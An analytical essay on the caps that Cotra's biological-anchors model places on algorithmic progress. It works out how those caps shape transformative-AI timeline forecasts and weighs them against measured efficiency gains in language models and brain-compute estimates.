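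Karnofsky replied that Cotra's report does not assume that developers will keep using the methods of 2020. He thought its estimates work best as soft upper bounds, because by the time developers can afford one path to TAI, somebody may already have taken it or a cheaper one. He also thought it wrong to be confident that a new approach would dominate by 2040, given that deep learning had produced most of the breakthroughs of the preceding decade. He defended the relevance of evolution's total computation by arguing that people can use computation at least as intelligently as natural selection did.

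This is a good defence of the anchors as bounds, but it doesn't support the particular caps. If the requirements are upper bounds, a cap that is too low only makes them looser. Cotra, however, preferred to treat the model's output as a rough central estimate. In that case, a cap that is too low makes the forecast too late unless something else compensates.

Ahuja and Schmidt report another reply, from Carl Shulman and a second commenter, that researchers tend to find good algorithms soon after they have enough computation to run them. Changes of method would then follow growth in computation fairly steadily, and the measured trends in efficiency would already include them. This would make the halving times more trustworthy and the caps less so, because a cap would also be a prediction that changes of method will stop or make little difference.

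Cotra accounted for new methods mainly when interpreting the model's results. She expected the model to underestimate the probability of TAI in the long run, around 2075 for example, because researchers would probably have found an entirely different path to TAI by then. A user who raises the caps to allow for new methods has already included some of this effect, so they should correct the resulting forecast by less.

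## Working out when a cap takes effect and how much it changes the forecast

A cap delays TAI under an anchor only if algorithmic progress reaches the cap before a project can afford the training run. The calculation therefore requires two dates, the year progress reaches the cap and the year affordable compute reaches the training requirement. The dates below are rough estimates calculated from a few of Cotra's inputs, not outputs of her spreadsheet, and they assume that algorithmic progress stops completely at the cap.

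A tenfold reduction takes 3.32 halvings, because 2^3.32 is about 10. The number of years needed to use up a cap is therefore

T = halving time × cap × 3.32.

For the medium-horizon anchor, this gives 2 × 3 × 3.32 = 19.9 years. The spreadsheet counts from 2025, so the cap takes effect in about 2045. Counting from 2020 would make the date for every anchor five years earlier.

### How fast affordable compute grows

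Hadshar lists the inputs for the other side of the calculation. Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and her 2022 update implies that a dollar would then buy 3.8e18 FLOP, so that run would use 3.8e27 FLOP. Spending doubles every 2.5 years until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's GDP, and FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years until it reaches 1e24.

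If that economy is the United States, with a GDP of about $21 trillion in 2020 and growth of 3% a year, spending reaches its limit in about 2047. The price of computation reaches its own limit in about 2070. Growth in affordable compute slows down at both points:

| Period | Affordable compute at the end (FLOP) | Years per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–2047 | 8e32 | 4 |
| 2047–2070 | 9e35 | 7.5 |
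| 2070–2100 | 2e36 | 78 |

The last column also shows how much a cap that is too low delays the TAI forecast. Each missing OOM pushes the forecast date back by about four years before 2047, seven or eight years between 2047 and 2070, and most of a century after that.

The doubling time for spending is less certain than it looks in the table. Cotra reasoned that a project could spend about $100 billion on its final training run by 2040, which implies a doubling time of roughly two years from 2025. She expected growth to slow as spending approached its limit. Hadshar used 2.5 years for the whole period, and Cotra confirmed that this made sense. A doubling time of two years would make TAI affordable about a year earlier under the medium-horizon anchor. It would not change dates after 2047, because spending has reached its limit by then in either case.

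### The dates for the six anchors

The next table compares the year each cap takes effect with the year the anchor's median requirement becomes affordable.

| Anchor | Cap takes effect | Affordable without a cap | Affordable with Cotra's cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2048 | 2026 | 2026 |
| Short-horizon network | 2045 | 2035 | 2035 |
| Genome | 2055 | 2042 | 2042 |
| Medium-horizon network | 2045 | 2043 | 2043 |
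| Long-horizon network | 2052 | 2053 | 2055 |
| Evolution | 2058 | 2064 | 2073 |

The caps don't change when four of the six medians become affordable. The medium-horizon median, which matters most because its anchor has the largest weight, becomes affordable about two years before its cap takes effect. The caps delay the long-horizon median by about two years and the evolution median by about nine.

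The cap affects the upper part of the distribution even for the first four anchors. If the medium-horizon requirement is 1e37 FLOP instead of 3e34, it would not be met until well after 2045, late enough for the cap to cause a delay. The caps therefore lower the chance of TAI late in the century more than they change the central date.

The evolution date is fragile. The anchor's floor of 1e36 FLOP is almost exactly the level at which affordable compute stops growing quickly, so small changes in the inputs can move the date by years. If the price of computation approached its limit gradually instead of stopping there, the date would be about 2077. The size of the cap has a much larger effect:

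| Cap (OOM) | Medium-horizon | Long-horizon | Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2051 | after 2100 | after 2100 |
| 2 | 2045 | 2073 | after 2100 |
| 3 | 2043 | 2063 | after 2100 |
| 4 | 2043 | 2055 | after 2100 |
| 5 | 2043 | 2053 | 2073 |
| 6 | 2043 | 2053 | 2064 |

Raising the evolution anchor's cap from 5 to 6 OOM makes its median date nine years earlier. Lowering the cap to 4 OOM keeps the median compute requirement from falling below 1e37 FLOP, about five times what a project could afford in 2100. If GDP then grew at 3% a year and nothing else improved, a project could not afford that much compute until about 2150. Rounding the cap to a whole number can therefore determine whether the evolution median is reachable this century. For the medium-horizon anchor, any cap of 3 OOM or more gives the same date.

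### Faster progress with the same caps

The caps look generous in these tables partly because Cotra's halving times are long. How large a cap has to be to cause no delay depends on how much of the gap algorithms would close on their own:

cap needed = gap × a / (a + g),

where the gap is the distance in OOM between the requirement and affordable compute in 2025, a is the number of OOM that algorithmic progress gains each year, and g is the number that affordable compute gains. The formula holds as long as both rates are constant, which means until about 2047.

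Under the medium-horizon anchor, the gap between required and affordable compute is 6.9 OOM. Algorithmic efficiency grows by 0.15 OOM a year and affordable compute by 0.24, so algorithms would close 38% of the gap, or about 2.7 OOM. This is just under Cotra's cap of 3 OOM, so the cap would not take effect.

Now suppose that algorithms become three times as efficient every year, a gain of 0.48 OOM. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, estimates a similar rate, with the computation needed for a given performance halving about every eight months. Algorithms would then close two thirds of the gap if the cap were at least about 4.6 OOM. They would reach Cotra's cap of 3 OOM by 2031.

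| Anchor | Cotra's halving time, with cap | 3x a year, with cap | 3x a year, no cap | Cap needed at 3x (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2026 | 2026 | 2026 | 0.3 |
| Short-horizon network | 2035 | 2031 | 2030 | 2.3 |
| Genome | 2042 | 2037 | 2033 | 3.9 |
| Medium-horizon network | 2043 | 2041 | 2035 | 4.6 |
| Long-horizon network | 2055 | 2055 | 2040 | 6.9 |
| Evolution | 2073 | 2073 | 2044 | 8.9 |

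Under the medium-horizon anchor, the faster rate brings the date forward by eight years without a cap, but by less than two years if the cap stays at 3 OOM, so the cap removes about four fifths of the effect. Under the long-horizon and evolution anchors, the faster rate doesn't change the date if the caps stay in place, because both take effect before TAI becomes affordable even at Cotra's slower rate.

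Faster algorithmic progress changes the capped dates very little. Ho and colleagues' estimate of the halving time has a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. At 22 months, progress reaches the medium-horizon cap in 18 years, and at 2 months it does so in less than two. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post from the AI risk research institute MIRI, gives two estimates of how much the compute needed to match an earlier model's capability falls each year, a factor of 16 and a factor of 60. Even at 16, progress would reach all six caps before 2030, and the forecast would then depend only on hardware and spending.

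Anyone who shortens a halving time should therefore also check the cap. If algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year, every cap except the lifetime anchor's is small enough to change the median date.

### The tournament forecasts

Hadshar's analysis of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is a good test because it paired a faster rate of algorithmic progress with Cotra's original caps. The tournament asked about the efficiency of image classifiers, as well as two quantities that resemble inputs to Cotra's model: the lowest price of computation on a widely used processor and the cost of the largest AI experiment. Each question was answered by 31 or 32 superforecasters.

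Their answers implied that compute would be much scarcer than Cotra had assumed. For 2024, the median forecasts were 7e17 FLOP per dollar and $35 million for the largest experiment. After that, the price of computation halved every 4.1 years and spending doubled every 8.4 years. Only algorithmic progress was faster than Cotra had assumed, with a halving time of 1.6 years. This figure came from forecasts for 2024 and 2030, and Hadshar applied it to 2025 through 2100.

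With these inputs, the spreadsheet gave the following probabilities that the computation for TAI is affordable:

| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's best guess | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2050 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | 2090 |
| Superforecasters, most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | 2065 |
| Superforecasters, most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

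The most aggressive row combines the superforecasters' low-end estimates of hardware prices with their high-end estimates of spending and algorithmic progress. The most conservative row does the reverse. All the rows are outputs of the model, not the superforecasters' own forecasts of TAI. In a survey after the tournament, their median probability of TAI by 2070 was 3.75%, while the model gave about 35% with their median inputs.

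Hadshar also tried a halving time of 2.72 years, using the guessed adjustment factor of 1.7. The change did not significantly shift the outputs.

Without caps, increasing the halving time by 70%, from 1.6 to 2.72 years, would reduce the total gain from algorithms by almost 6 OOM by 2100. The formula for T suggests why the effect is smaller with caps. Progress reaches the medium-horizon cap in about 2041 with the shorter halving time and in about 2052 with the longer one. By 2070, it has reached all six caps at either rate, so the requirements are the same.

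A simplified version of the model can test this explanation. Suppose that the distribution around each anchor's median is normal in OOM, with a standard deviation of 3.5, and that the anchors keep their 2020 weights. With the superforecasters' median inputs, this gives 20% by 2050, 36% by 2070 and 62% by 2100, close to the spreadsheet's 20%, 35% and 60%. Changing the halving time and removing the caps then gives:

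| Year | 1.6 years, with caps | 2.72 years, with caps | 1.6 years, no caps | 2.72 years, no caps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 20% | 19% | 34% | 21% |
| 2070 | 36% | 36% | 72% | 51% |
| 2100 | 62% | 62% | 90% | 83% |

The forecast appears robust to the adjustment almost entirely because of the caps. With the caps in place, the adjustment makes a difference of about one percentage point in 2050 and none in 2070 or 2100, compared with 13 points in 2050 and 21 points in 2070 without them.

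The caps also explain much of the late median date. In the simplified model, the superforecasters' inputs give a median of about 2086 with caps and about 2058 without. The difference is large because affordable compute grows slowly under these inputs, taking about nine years to increase tenfold. Each tenfold efficiency gain that a cap rules out therefore delays the forecast by about nine years.

Hadshar concluded that hardware prices and spending accounted for most of the difference between the superforecasters' forecast and Cotra's, with spending the largest factor. This is right for the spreadsheet as it stands. But the superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, and the caps kept this from changing the forecast much. With higher caps, their optimism about algorithms would have offset a good part of their pessimism about compute.

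### Whether correcting the rate repairs the forecast

In his retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander asks why a model with mostly sound assumptions produced a date that now looks about twenty years too late. He takes his figures from a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared earlier forecasts with data from Epoch AI. The forecasts assumed that algorithms would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 3.0. Effective compute, which combines physical compute with better algorithms, had grown 10.7-fold a year instead of the forecast 3.6-fold. Alexander concludes that correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress "would have gotten it very close".

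The recalculated date he cites, 2030, comes from a different model. In 2023, Tom Davidson extended Cotra's approach by letting AI speed up AI research, and Crox put the new figures into Davidson's model. That model has one training requirement instead of six anchors, each with its own cap. It also makes algorithmic progress depend on the resources that go into research, so faster progress can reinforce itself.

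When Crox raised the growth rates of both physical compute and algorithms, the date of full economic automation moved from 2040 to late 2034. He reached dates around 2030 only after also lowering the training requirement from 1e36 to 2e32 FLOP, arguing that existing AI could already automate a small share of AI research. The 2030 date is therefore weak evidence of how much correcting one parameter would change the forecast, even in Davidson's model.

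In Cotra's own model, the correction does little unless the caps change as well. The simplified version, now with Cotra's price and spending inputs, gives these results:

| Result | Cotra's halving times, with caps | Cotra's halving times, no caps | 3x a year, with caps | 3x a year, no caps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability by 2040 | 35% | 35% | 43% | 70% |
| Probability by 2050 | 58% | 61% | 60% | 89% |
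| Probability by 2100 | 78% | 90% | 78% | 90% |
| Median year | 2045 | 2045 | 2043 | 2035 |

The first column's probability for 2050 is higher than the 46% Hadshar reports for Cotra's best guess. One likely reason is that compute is cheaper in the 2022 update, and the simplification may add to the difference, so comparisons between columns are more reliable than the individual probabilities. In these comparisons, correcting the rate brings the median forward by about two years with the caps and by about ten without them.

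Alexander's claim is about the 2020 forecast, and it is even weaker at the prices Cotra used then. Her 2022 corrections for chips, discounts and utilisation together make compute between 6 and 14 times cheaper. If compute in 2025 costs ten times as much as in the 2022 inputs, the medium-horizon median becomes affordable in about 2045 whether algorithmic efficiency improves at Cotra's rate or at 3x a year, because both rates have reached the 3 OOM cap by then. Without the cap, the faster rate would give about 2036.

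Alexander also says that correcting two parameters, compute growth and algorithmic progress, would have produced a prescient forecast. That claim is better supported. Suppose physical compute grows 3.6x a year, the rate in Epoch AI's data, until spending reaches 1% of GDP in about 2031, and then follows Cotra's slower trends. With algorithms improving 3x a year, the medium-horizon date is about 2036 with the cap and 2032 without it. Fast growth in compute shortens the delay caused by a low cap, but the delay is still about four years.

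Alexander thinks a formal sensitivity analysis, with probability distributions for the trends, could have identified algorithmic progress as a crucial input. That would depend on how the analysis treated the caps. Removing the caps but keeping Cotra's halving times leaves the median at 2045, and speeding up progress but keeping the original caps moves it only to 2043. An analyst who changed one input at a time could conclude that neither matters much, although changing both moves the median by about ten years.

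## Comparing the caps with measured gains in algorithms

A cap limits the total gain, so one can compare a measured rate of progress with it only after multiplying the rate by the time it lasted. Regardless of how fast progress was, a final gain of a factor of 50 would fit all six of Cotra's caps, and a gain of more than a factor of a million would exceed them all.

Steady progress is also weak evidence that no cap exists. On Cotra's logistic curve, the growth rate is the initial rate multiplied by (1 − E/M), where E is the efficiency gain so far and M is the cap, both written as factors. With a cap of 5 OOM, growth has slowed by only 1% after a gain of 3 OOM and by 10% after 4 OOM. Someone tracking the rate would see almost no sign of the cap until gains had nearly reached it. Measured gains can refute a cap only if their total exceeds it.

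### The two records Cotra started from

Her main source was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), an OpenAI study of image classifiers. It measured how much computation later designs needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012, on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. By 2019 the computation needed had fallen by a factor of 44, halving every 16 months. Hardware improving at the pace of Moore's law would have gained a factor of 11 over the same seven years.

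A factor of 44 is 1.6 OOM, which is below all six caps but not by much. Another year and a half at the same rate would have taken the total past 2 OOM.

The figure depends heavily on the choice of task. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* criticises the method for being sensitive to the exact benchmark and accuracy threshold. Matching AlexNet was also an easy task by 2019, and according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, later research found that measured progress can be ten times as fast on hard tasks as on easy ones.

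Cotra's second record comes from mixed integer programming, the problem of finding the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft on each route. Hernandez and Brown reported that, on fixed hardware, the time commercial software took to solve a standard set of these problems halved about every 13 months from 1996 to 2017. Over 21 years that makes 19.4 halvings, a factor of nearly 700,000, or 5.8 OOM. This is more than the evolution anchor's cap of 5 OOM, the largest of the six, and the gain took about a quarter of the time the caps cover.

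Another comparison in the same field gives a much smaller total. Ho and colleagues (2024) cite work by Koch and others, who compared solvers from about 2001 with solvers from 2020. Excluding hardware gains, the newer solvers were 50 times faster on mixed integer problems. That is a gain of 1.7 OOM, whereas a halving every 13 months would have given more than 5. Part of the gap may come from problems that the old solvers could not solve at all. Koch and colleagues considered the ability to solve these the more important advance, and an average speed-up captures it poorly. The long record that looks most damaging to the caps is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

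Cotra lengthened her halving times partly because both records come from narrow tasks, and the same adjustment could apply to total gains. Lengthening the 13-month halving time by a factor of 1.7, Hadshar's guess at Cotra's adjustment, still gives a gain of 3.4 OOM over 21 years, which exceeds four of the six caps. Reducing the total to 2 OOM would require a factor of almost three.

Her argument also gives a reason to expect slower progress rather than an end to progress. Epoch AI's later forecasting tool, the *Direct approach interactive model*, addresses the same concern by adjusting only the rate. It starts from 0.4 OOM a year, an estimate for computer vision with an 80% interval of 0.24 to 0.78, and applies a "domain transfer multiplier" to allow for a different pace on transformative models.

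### Measurements on language models

Cotra's objection to narrow tasks applies less to language models, because they do many kinds of work and most companies trying to build general AI rely on them. The 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, the source of the halving time of about eight months in the previous section, covers 231 models from 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues measured how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, an older collection. They fitted an equation in which prediction error falls as a model gets more parameters and more data. The equation represents algorithmic progress as exponential growth over time in the value of each parameter and each piece of data.

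The original 95% interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months. Updated data widened it to 2–22 months, a gain of 1.5x to 64x a year. The total gain over the whole period was about 22,000x, or 4.3 OOM, but much of it came before 2020 and is already included in Cotra's starting requirements. At 3x a year, the six years since 2020 would add 2.9 OOM.

Public discussion relies heavily on this one estimate. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the improvement at roughly 2x to 6x a year, citing a single study from 2024.

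A newer method avoids relying on one test of text prediction. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b,

where k is the benefit of extra computation and b is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since models of one generation share the same methods. This gave k = 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

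The result depends on only twelve Llama models. Using Llama 2 alone gives 4x a year, using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20x, and the full range runs from 1x (no progress) to 50x. Following the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones gives 9x, with a range of 3x to 40x.

MIRI's estimates of 16x and 60x a year, mentioned in the previous section, do not rely on such an equation. The post takes a score on an index of ten benchmarks and finds the least computation anyone had used to reach it by each date. For the level that GPT-4 passed in March 2023, the fitted line falls by 0.93 OOM a year until July 2025. That is a fall of 2.2 OOM, or a factor of about 150, in less than two and a half years, without extrapolating beyond the data. The post's overall estimate, which also draws on other studies, is 20x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

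Two groups ran experiments instead of comparing published models, and both found less progress. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without the main innovations of the preceding decade. The gains they measured, combined with estimates from other papers, came to less than 100x at small scale. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, at about 1e22 FLOP, they estimated a gain of 3,360x since 2012, or 2.1x a year.

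Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, chose one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on combinations of the two with up to 1e19 FLOP and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Going from the 2019 recipe and text to those of 2025 improved efficiency by 1.57x a year, a total of 1.2 OOM. Of these studies, only this one has a baseline close to Cotra's 2020 starting point, but its largest runs used a ten-thousandth of GPT-3's training computation.

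Anson Ho, first author on the 2024 and 2025 papers above, reviewed most of this evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess for the efficiency gain, including gains in the training that follows the main text-prediction phase, is 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. He added that his guess might change from day to day.

The next table projects each rate over six years, to compare it with caps of 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5 OOM.

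| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Gain in six years (OOM) | Range (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 3x | 2.9 | 1.1–10.8 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Most capable models, many benchmarks | 6x | 4.7 | 0–10.2 |
| MIRI | Matching earlier models, 2023–2025 | 20x | 7.8 | 1.8–13.8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments extrapolated to 2023 scale | 2.1x | 1.9 | not given |
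| Patel and Han | Small experiments, 2019–2025 | 1.57x | 1.2 | 1.0–1.3 |
| Epoch AI | Judgement based on a survey | 10x | 6.0 | 1.8–10.2 |

Taken at face value, four of the six central estimates already exceed the caps of 2 OOM, and two exceed all the caps. Even the lowest estimate exceeds the gain of 0.5 to 0.9 OOM in six years that Cotra's halving times imply.

The ranges are not strictly comparable, because they represent different levels of confidence. The estimates are also not independent, because Ho worked on three of them and several studies draw on the same databases of models. He also reports an objection from Parker Whitfill to the 2024 paper, which assumed that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time. Without that assumption, growth could be as much as nine times slower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three well-known estimates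 with halving times of six to eight months should not be reassuring. According to the post, two of them concern training and are misleading for different reasons. The third concerns the cost of running a finished model.

Ho himself had doubts about the totals. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so an efficiency gain of 10x a year would make DeepSeek-V3 nearly a million times as efficient as GPT-2, and their designs do not look different enough to explain that. He suggested that larger training runs and better data also contributed to the gains, and both affect what the totals mean for a cap.

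### Gains that grow with the training run

An innovation can save a larger share of computation in a large training run than in a small one. Gundlach and colleagues found this pattern when they compared transformers with LSTMs, the standard networks for language before 2017. According to Epoch AI's reading of their results, the transformer needed 6.3 times less computation than the LSTM at 1e15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3e16 FLOP, so its advantage grew about 2.6-fold with each tenfold increase in computation. Most of the other changes they tested gave a small gain that stayed the same at every scale.

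The measured rate of progress therefore depends on the reference model. If developers train the same kind of transformer with more computation every year, its advantage over an LSTM keeps growing, so a researcher who uses the LSTM as a reference will record rapid algorithmic progress even if the algorithms haven't changed. For a recent type of transformer, Gundlach and colleagues calculate a gain of 63% a year relative to LSTMs and zero relative to ordinary transformers.

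Cotra's caps limit gains relative to the algorithms of 2020, which already included the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues account for a total gain of 3,360x, of which replacing LSTMs with transformers contributes a factor of 352. The Chinchilla results of 2022, which led developers to train smaller models on more data, contribute another factor of 3.7, and all the remaining innovations contribute 2.6. Some of those remaining innovations are older than 2020, so the gain from 2020 to 2023 was at most about 10x, or 1 OOM. That is half of the lowest cap in three years, but it is much weaker evidence against the caps than a gain of 3.5 OOM would be.

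However, these figures apply to runs of about 1e22 FLOP, and Cotra's anchors run from 1e28 to 1e41. An innovation that looks minor today could matter enormously at that size. Suppose that the improvements made after 2020 are worth nothing at 1e25 FLOP and double in value with each further tenfold increase in computation:

| Anchor | Median in 2020 (FLOP) | Gain at that scale (OOM) | Cotra's cap (OOM) |
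|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e28 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Short-horizon network | 1e31 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Genome | 3e33 | 2.6 | 3 |
| Medium-horizon network | 3e34 | 2.9 | 3 |
| Long-horizon network | 1e38 | 3.9 | 4 |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 4.8 | 5 |

The starting point of 1e25 FLOP is made up. It was chosen because it brings most of the gains close to the caps. Whatever the starting point, if gains grow with scale, an anchor with a higher compute requirement should have a higher cap, even if 2020 algorithms are no more wasteful under that anchor. This is a better reason for Cotra's ordering than the one she gave, because experiments can test it, but it does not necessarily support her numbers. If gains grew 2.6-fold with each tenfold increase in compute, as they did for the transformer, the evolution cap would be 5.4 OOM above the lifetime cap instead of 3.

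There is little evidence for such growth. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3, and extrapolated across several orders of magnitude to reach even the training runs of 2023. They also note that better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. A literature review described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* supports the general idea. It found that the largest past advances needed a lot of computation to develop and validate. But some gains may shrink with scale. Patel and Han expect careful selection of training text to help small models most, because large ones have spare capacity.

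### Catching up with existing models

MIRI's post distinguishes catch-up progress from frontier progress. Catch-up progress is how quickly the computation needed to match an existing capability falls. Frontier progress is how much algorithmic improvements advance the best models for a given amount of computation. The cap concerns frontier progress, because the forecast is about the first transformative model.

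Catching up is easier partly because the earlier model can help train the later one. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, and researchers usually don't count the computation used to train the larger model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's capability while using about 3% of its training computation. That is a gain of 1.5 OOM, but the method requires a trained BERT. Nobody can distil the first transformative model from an earlier one, although weaker models could still write training material for it.

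So the 150-fold fall since GPT-4 exceeds a cap of 2 OOM but does not refute it. In the comments on the post, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind gave further reasons to think the method overstates progress. Developers increasingly train for the benchmarks, test questions leak into training data, and newer models often reason at length before answering, which moves some of the compute from training to use. The results for individual capability levels also ranged from a 2-fold to a 30,000-fold fall per year. Shah nevertheless agreed that 3x a year is too low for catch-up progress.

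The 2025 estimate by Ho and colleagues is closer to what a cap describes, because it leaves out models known to be distilled and tracks the most capable ones. Its central rate of 6x a year is the best evidence that frontier progress has passed 2 orders of magnitude since 2020. But Ho and colleagues assume that algorithmic gains are the same at every scale, and they did not have enough data to test this.

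### Better data

Cotra's caps cover architectures and learning algorithms, but most of the studies above count anything that lowers the computation needed, including better training data. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that data explains most of the measured gains. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often machine-written text aimed at the tasks they care about. He thinks algorithms contributed more again in 2025, through new network designs and the success of reinforcement learning.

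Patel and Han measured the gains from better text and better recipes separately, finding 12x and 3.7x respectively at 1e19 FLOP. If only the recipes count, as Cotra's definition strictly requires, progress from 2019 to 2025 comes to 0.6 OOM, less than a third of the lowest cap. They caution that many recipe changes had another purpose, such as keeping very large training runs stable, and so barely appear as compute savings.

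Anyone setting a cap has to decide whether it includes gains from data. Including them makes sense for a forecast of affordability, since a developer saves the same money whether a gain comes from data or algorithms. But gains from data may not carry over to TAI. Filtering the web works because the web already contains good text on the subjects in the benchmarks, and nobody has a comparable stock of examples of, say, running a company for ten years. These gains are also finite, since most of the collections that Patel and Han compared are selections from the same web archive.

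### What would refute a cap

None of these studies measures the training requirement for TAI, because nobody knows what it is. Even the arrival of TAI alone would not show whether the caps were right. If a developer trained it with 1e27 FLOP, well below the short-horizon anchor's floor of 1e29, the cap of 2 OOM might have been too low, or the anchor's starting requirement of 1e31 too high.

To tell these apart, researchers would have to estimate how much computation the same system would have required in 2020. They could train a series of models of increasing size with GPT-3's methods and data, and extrapolate to the performance of the finished system. If the estimate were more than 100 times the computation the developer used, a cap of 2 OOM would be too low. For the caps of 3, 4 and 5 OOM, the thresholds would be 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 times.

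Researchers can make the same comparison today with a broad set of difficult tasks in place of TAI. To test a cap fairly, they would have to count all the training computation, exclude training data written by stronger models, use tasks that developers had not trained for, and repeat the comparison at several scales. If the ratio exceeded 100 in the largest runs and was still growing with scale, a defender of a 2 OOM cap would have to explain why TAI should benefit less from new algorithms than these tasks do.

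The closest thing to such a test is a comparison in Epoch AI's survey between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 OpenAI model that took about the same amount of computation to train. The newer model does much better on MMLU, a wide-ranging exam, which implies a gain of 2x to 5x a year, or 1.5 to 3.5 OOM over five years. But this is only one benchmark, and gpt-oss-20b may have learned from a larger model. Together with the 2025 estimate from Ho and colleagues, the comparison suggests that a cap of 2 OOM is too low, but does not refute it. The evidence on a cap of 3 OOM is weaker still, and caps of 4 and 5 OOM remain practically untested.

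Someone who accepts Cotra's reasoning could also respond to large gains by changing the weights of the anchors. If the algorithms of 2020 turned out to have wasted 99% of their computation, that would count against the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, which imply fairly efficient algorithms, and in favour of the anchors with higher requirements. Large measured gains could therefore make the forecast earlier by raising the cap, or later by shifting weight to the higher anchors.

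## Other ways to set a limit

To justify a particular cap, a forecaster needs to estimate where progress will end. The human brain is the natural starting point because it is the only system known to have learned everything people can do.

### The brain's lifetime computation as a floor

In his *Takeoff speeds report*, Tom Davidson gives 1e15 FLOP per second as a standard median estimate for the brain, though he questions how meaningful the concept is. At that rate, a brain performs about 1e24 FLOP in its first 1e9 seconds, or nearly 32 years. If algorithms can eventually match the brain, the lifetime anchor's requirement of 1e28 FLOP can fall by 4 OOM, twice Cotra's cap. Even at her slow halving time of 3.5 years, progress would cover 4 OOM by about 2071, so lack of time doesn't explain the difference.

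Cotra's cap instead keeps the requirement from falling below 1e26 FLOP. The best algorithms of 2100 would still need a hundred times as much computation as a human brain performs by age 32.

The lifetime anchor starts 4 OOM above the brain's own figure. One of those OOM probably comes from Cotra's general assumption that TAI would need ten times as much computation per second as a brain. Hobbhahn disagreed, and his best guess in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* is that TAI would need about a third as much as a brain, or half an OOM less.

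Cotra's allowances for slower learning and for compute requirements that somebody would already have met can help explain the remaining 3 OOM. If the initial median was 1e25 FLOP, with a standard deviation of 3 OOM, removing everything below 1e23 FLOP (about what GPT-3 took to train) would raise the median to 1e26 FLOP. Slower learning would then have to account for the other 2 OOM.

These adjustments all describe 2020 methods. None of them implies that a machine must always need more computation than a brain to learn the same things, so better algorithms could in principle remove all 4 OOM.

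Later training runs also suggest that the gap is large. Epoch AI estimated that the largest run up to 2023 used about 1e25 FLOP, ten times a brain's lifetime total, but that run did not produce TAI. Davidson calculated that computation equal to a brain's cost about $10 an hour on rented chips, so 32 years of it would have cost less than $3 million. Developers could afford that, but they lacked a method that learns as much as a brain does from the same computation and experience. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), wrote that data efficiency might so far have progressed only a small fraction of the way to human level.

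Cotra's handicap of about 2 OOM for human designs compared with evolved ones could justify the 1e26 floor. If that handicap is permanent, machines will always need about 100 times the brain's 1e24 FLOP. However, she did not give this as her reason, and she also subtracted 1 OOM for tasks TAI can skip, which would put the floor at 1e25 and the cap at 3 OOM.

A more serious objection is that evolution has already shaped a newborn's brain, including its structure, how it learns and what it finds rewarding. On this view, 1e24 FLOP covers only the last stage of training, much as the compute used to fine-tune a model excludes the compute used to pretrain it. A full account would include evolution's compute, which Cotra estimated at 1e41 FLOP.

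The size of the genome limits how much evolution can pass on in this way. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which fit into less than 1e9 bytes. Cotra's hypothetical model has 3e14 parameters, so the genome has less than one byte for every 300,000 of them. The genome is far too small to store a trained network, but it can store the design of a network that learns well. A developer who knew that design could write it into the training program and would not have to spend compute repeating evolution.

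That doesn't make the design easy to find. The code of a combination lock is short too, but finding it by trial and error can take a very long time. So the objection doesn't refute the claim that some algorithm can do the job with 1e24 FLOP, but it is a good reason to doubt that researchers will find that algorithm by 2100. They might also find only part of the design and make up for the missing inborn knowledge with extra training. Nobody has measured how much extra training that would take, but if it took 99 times as much computation as a lifetime of learning, the floor would be 1e26 FLOP, where Cotra put it.

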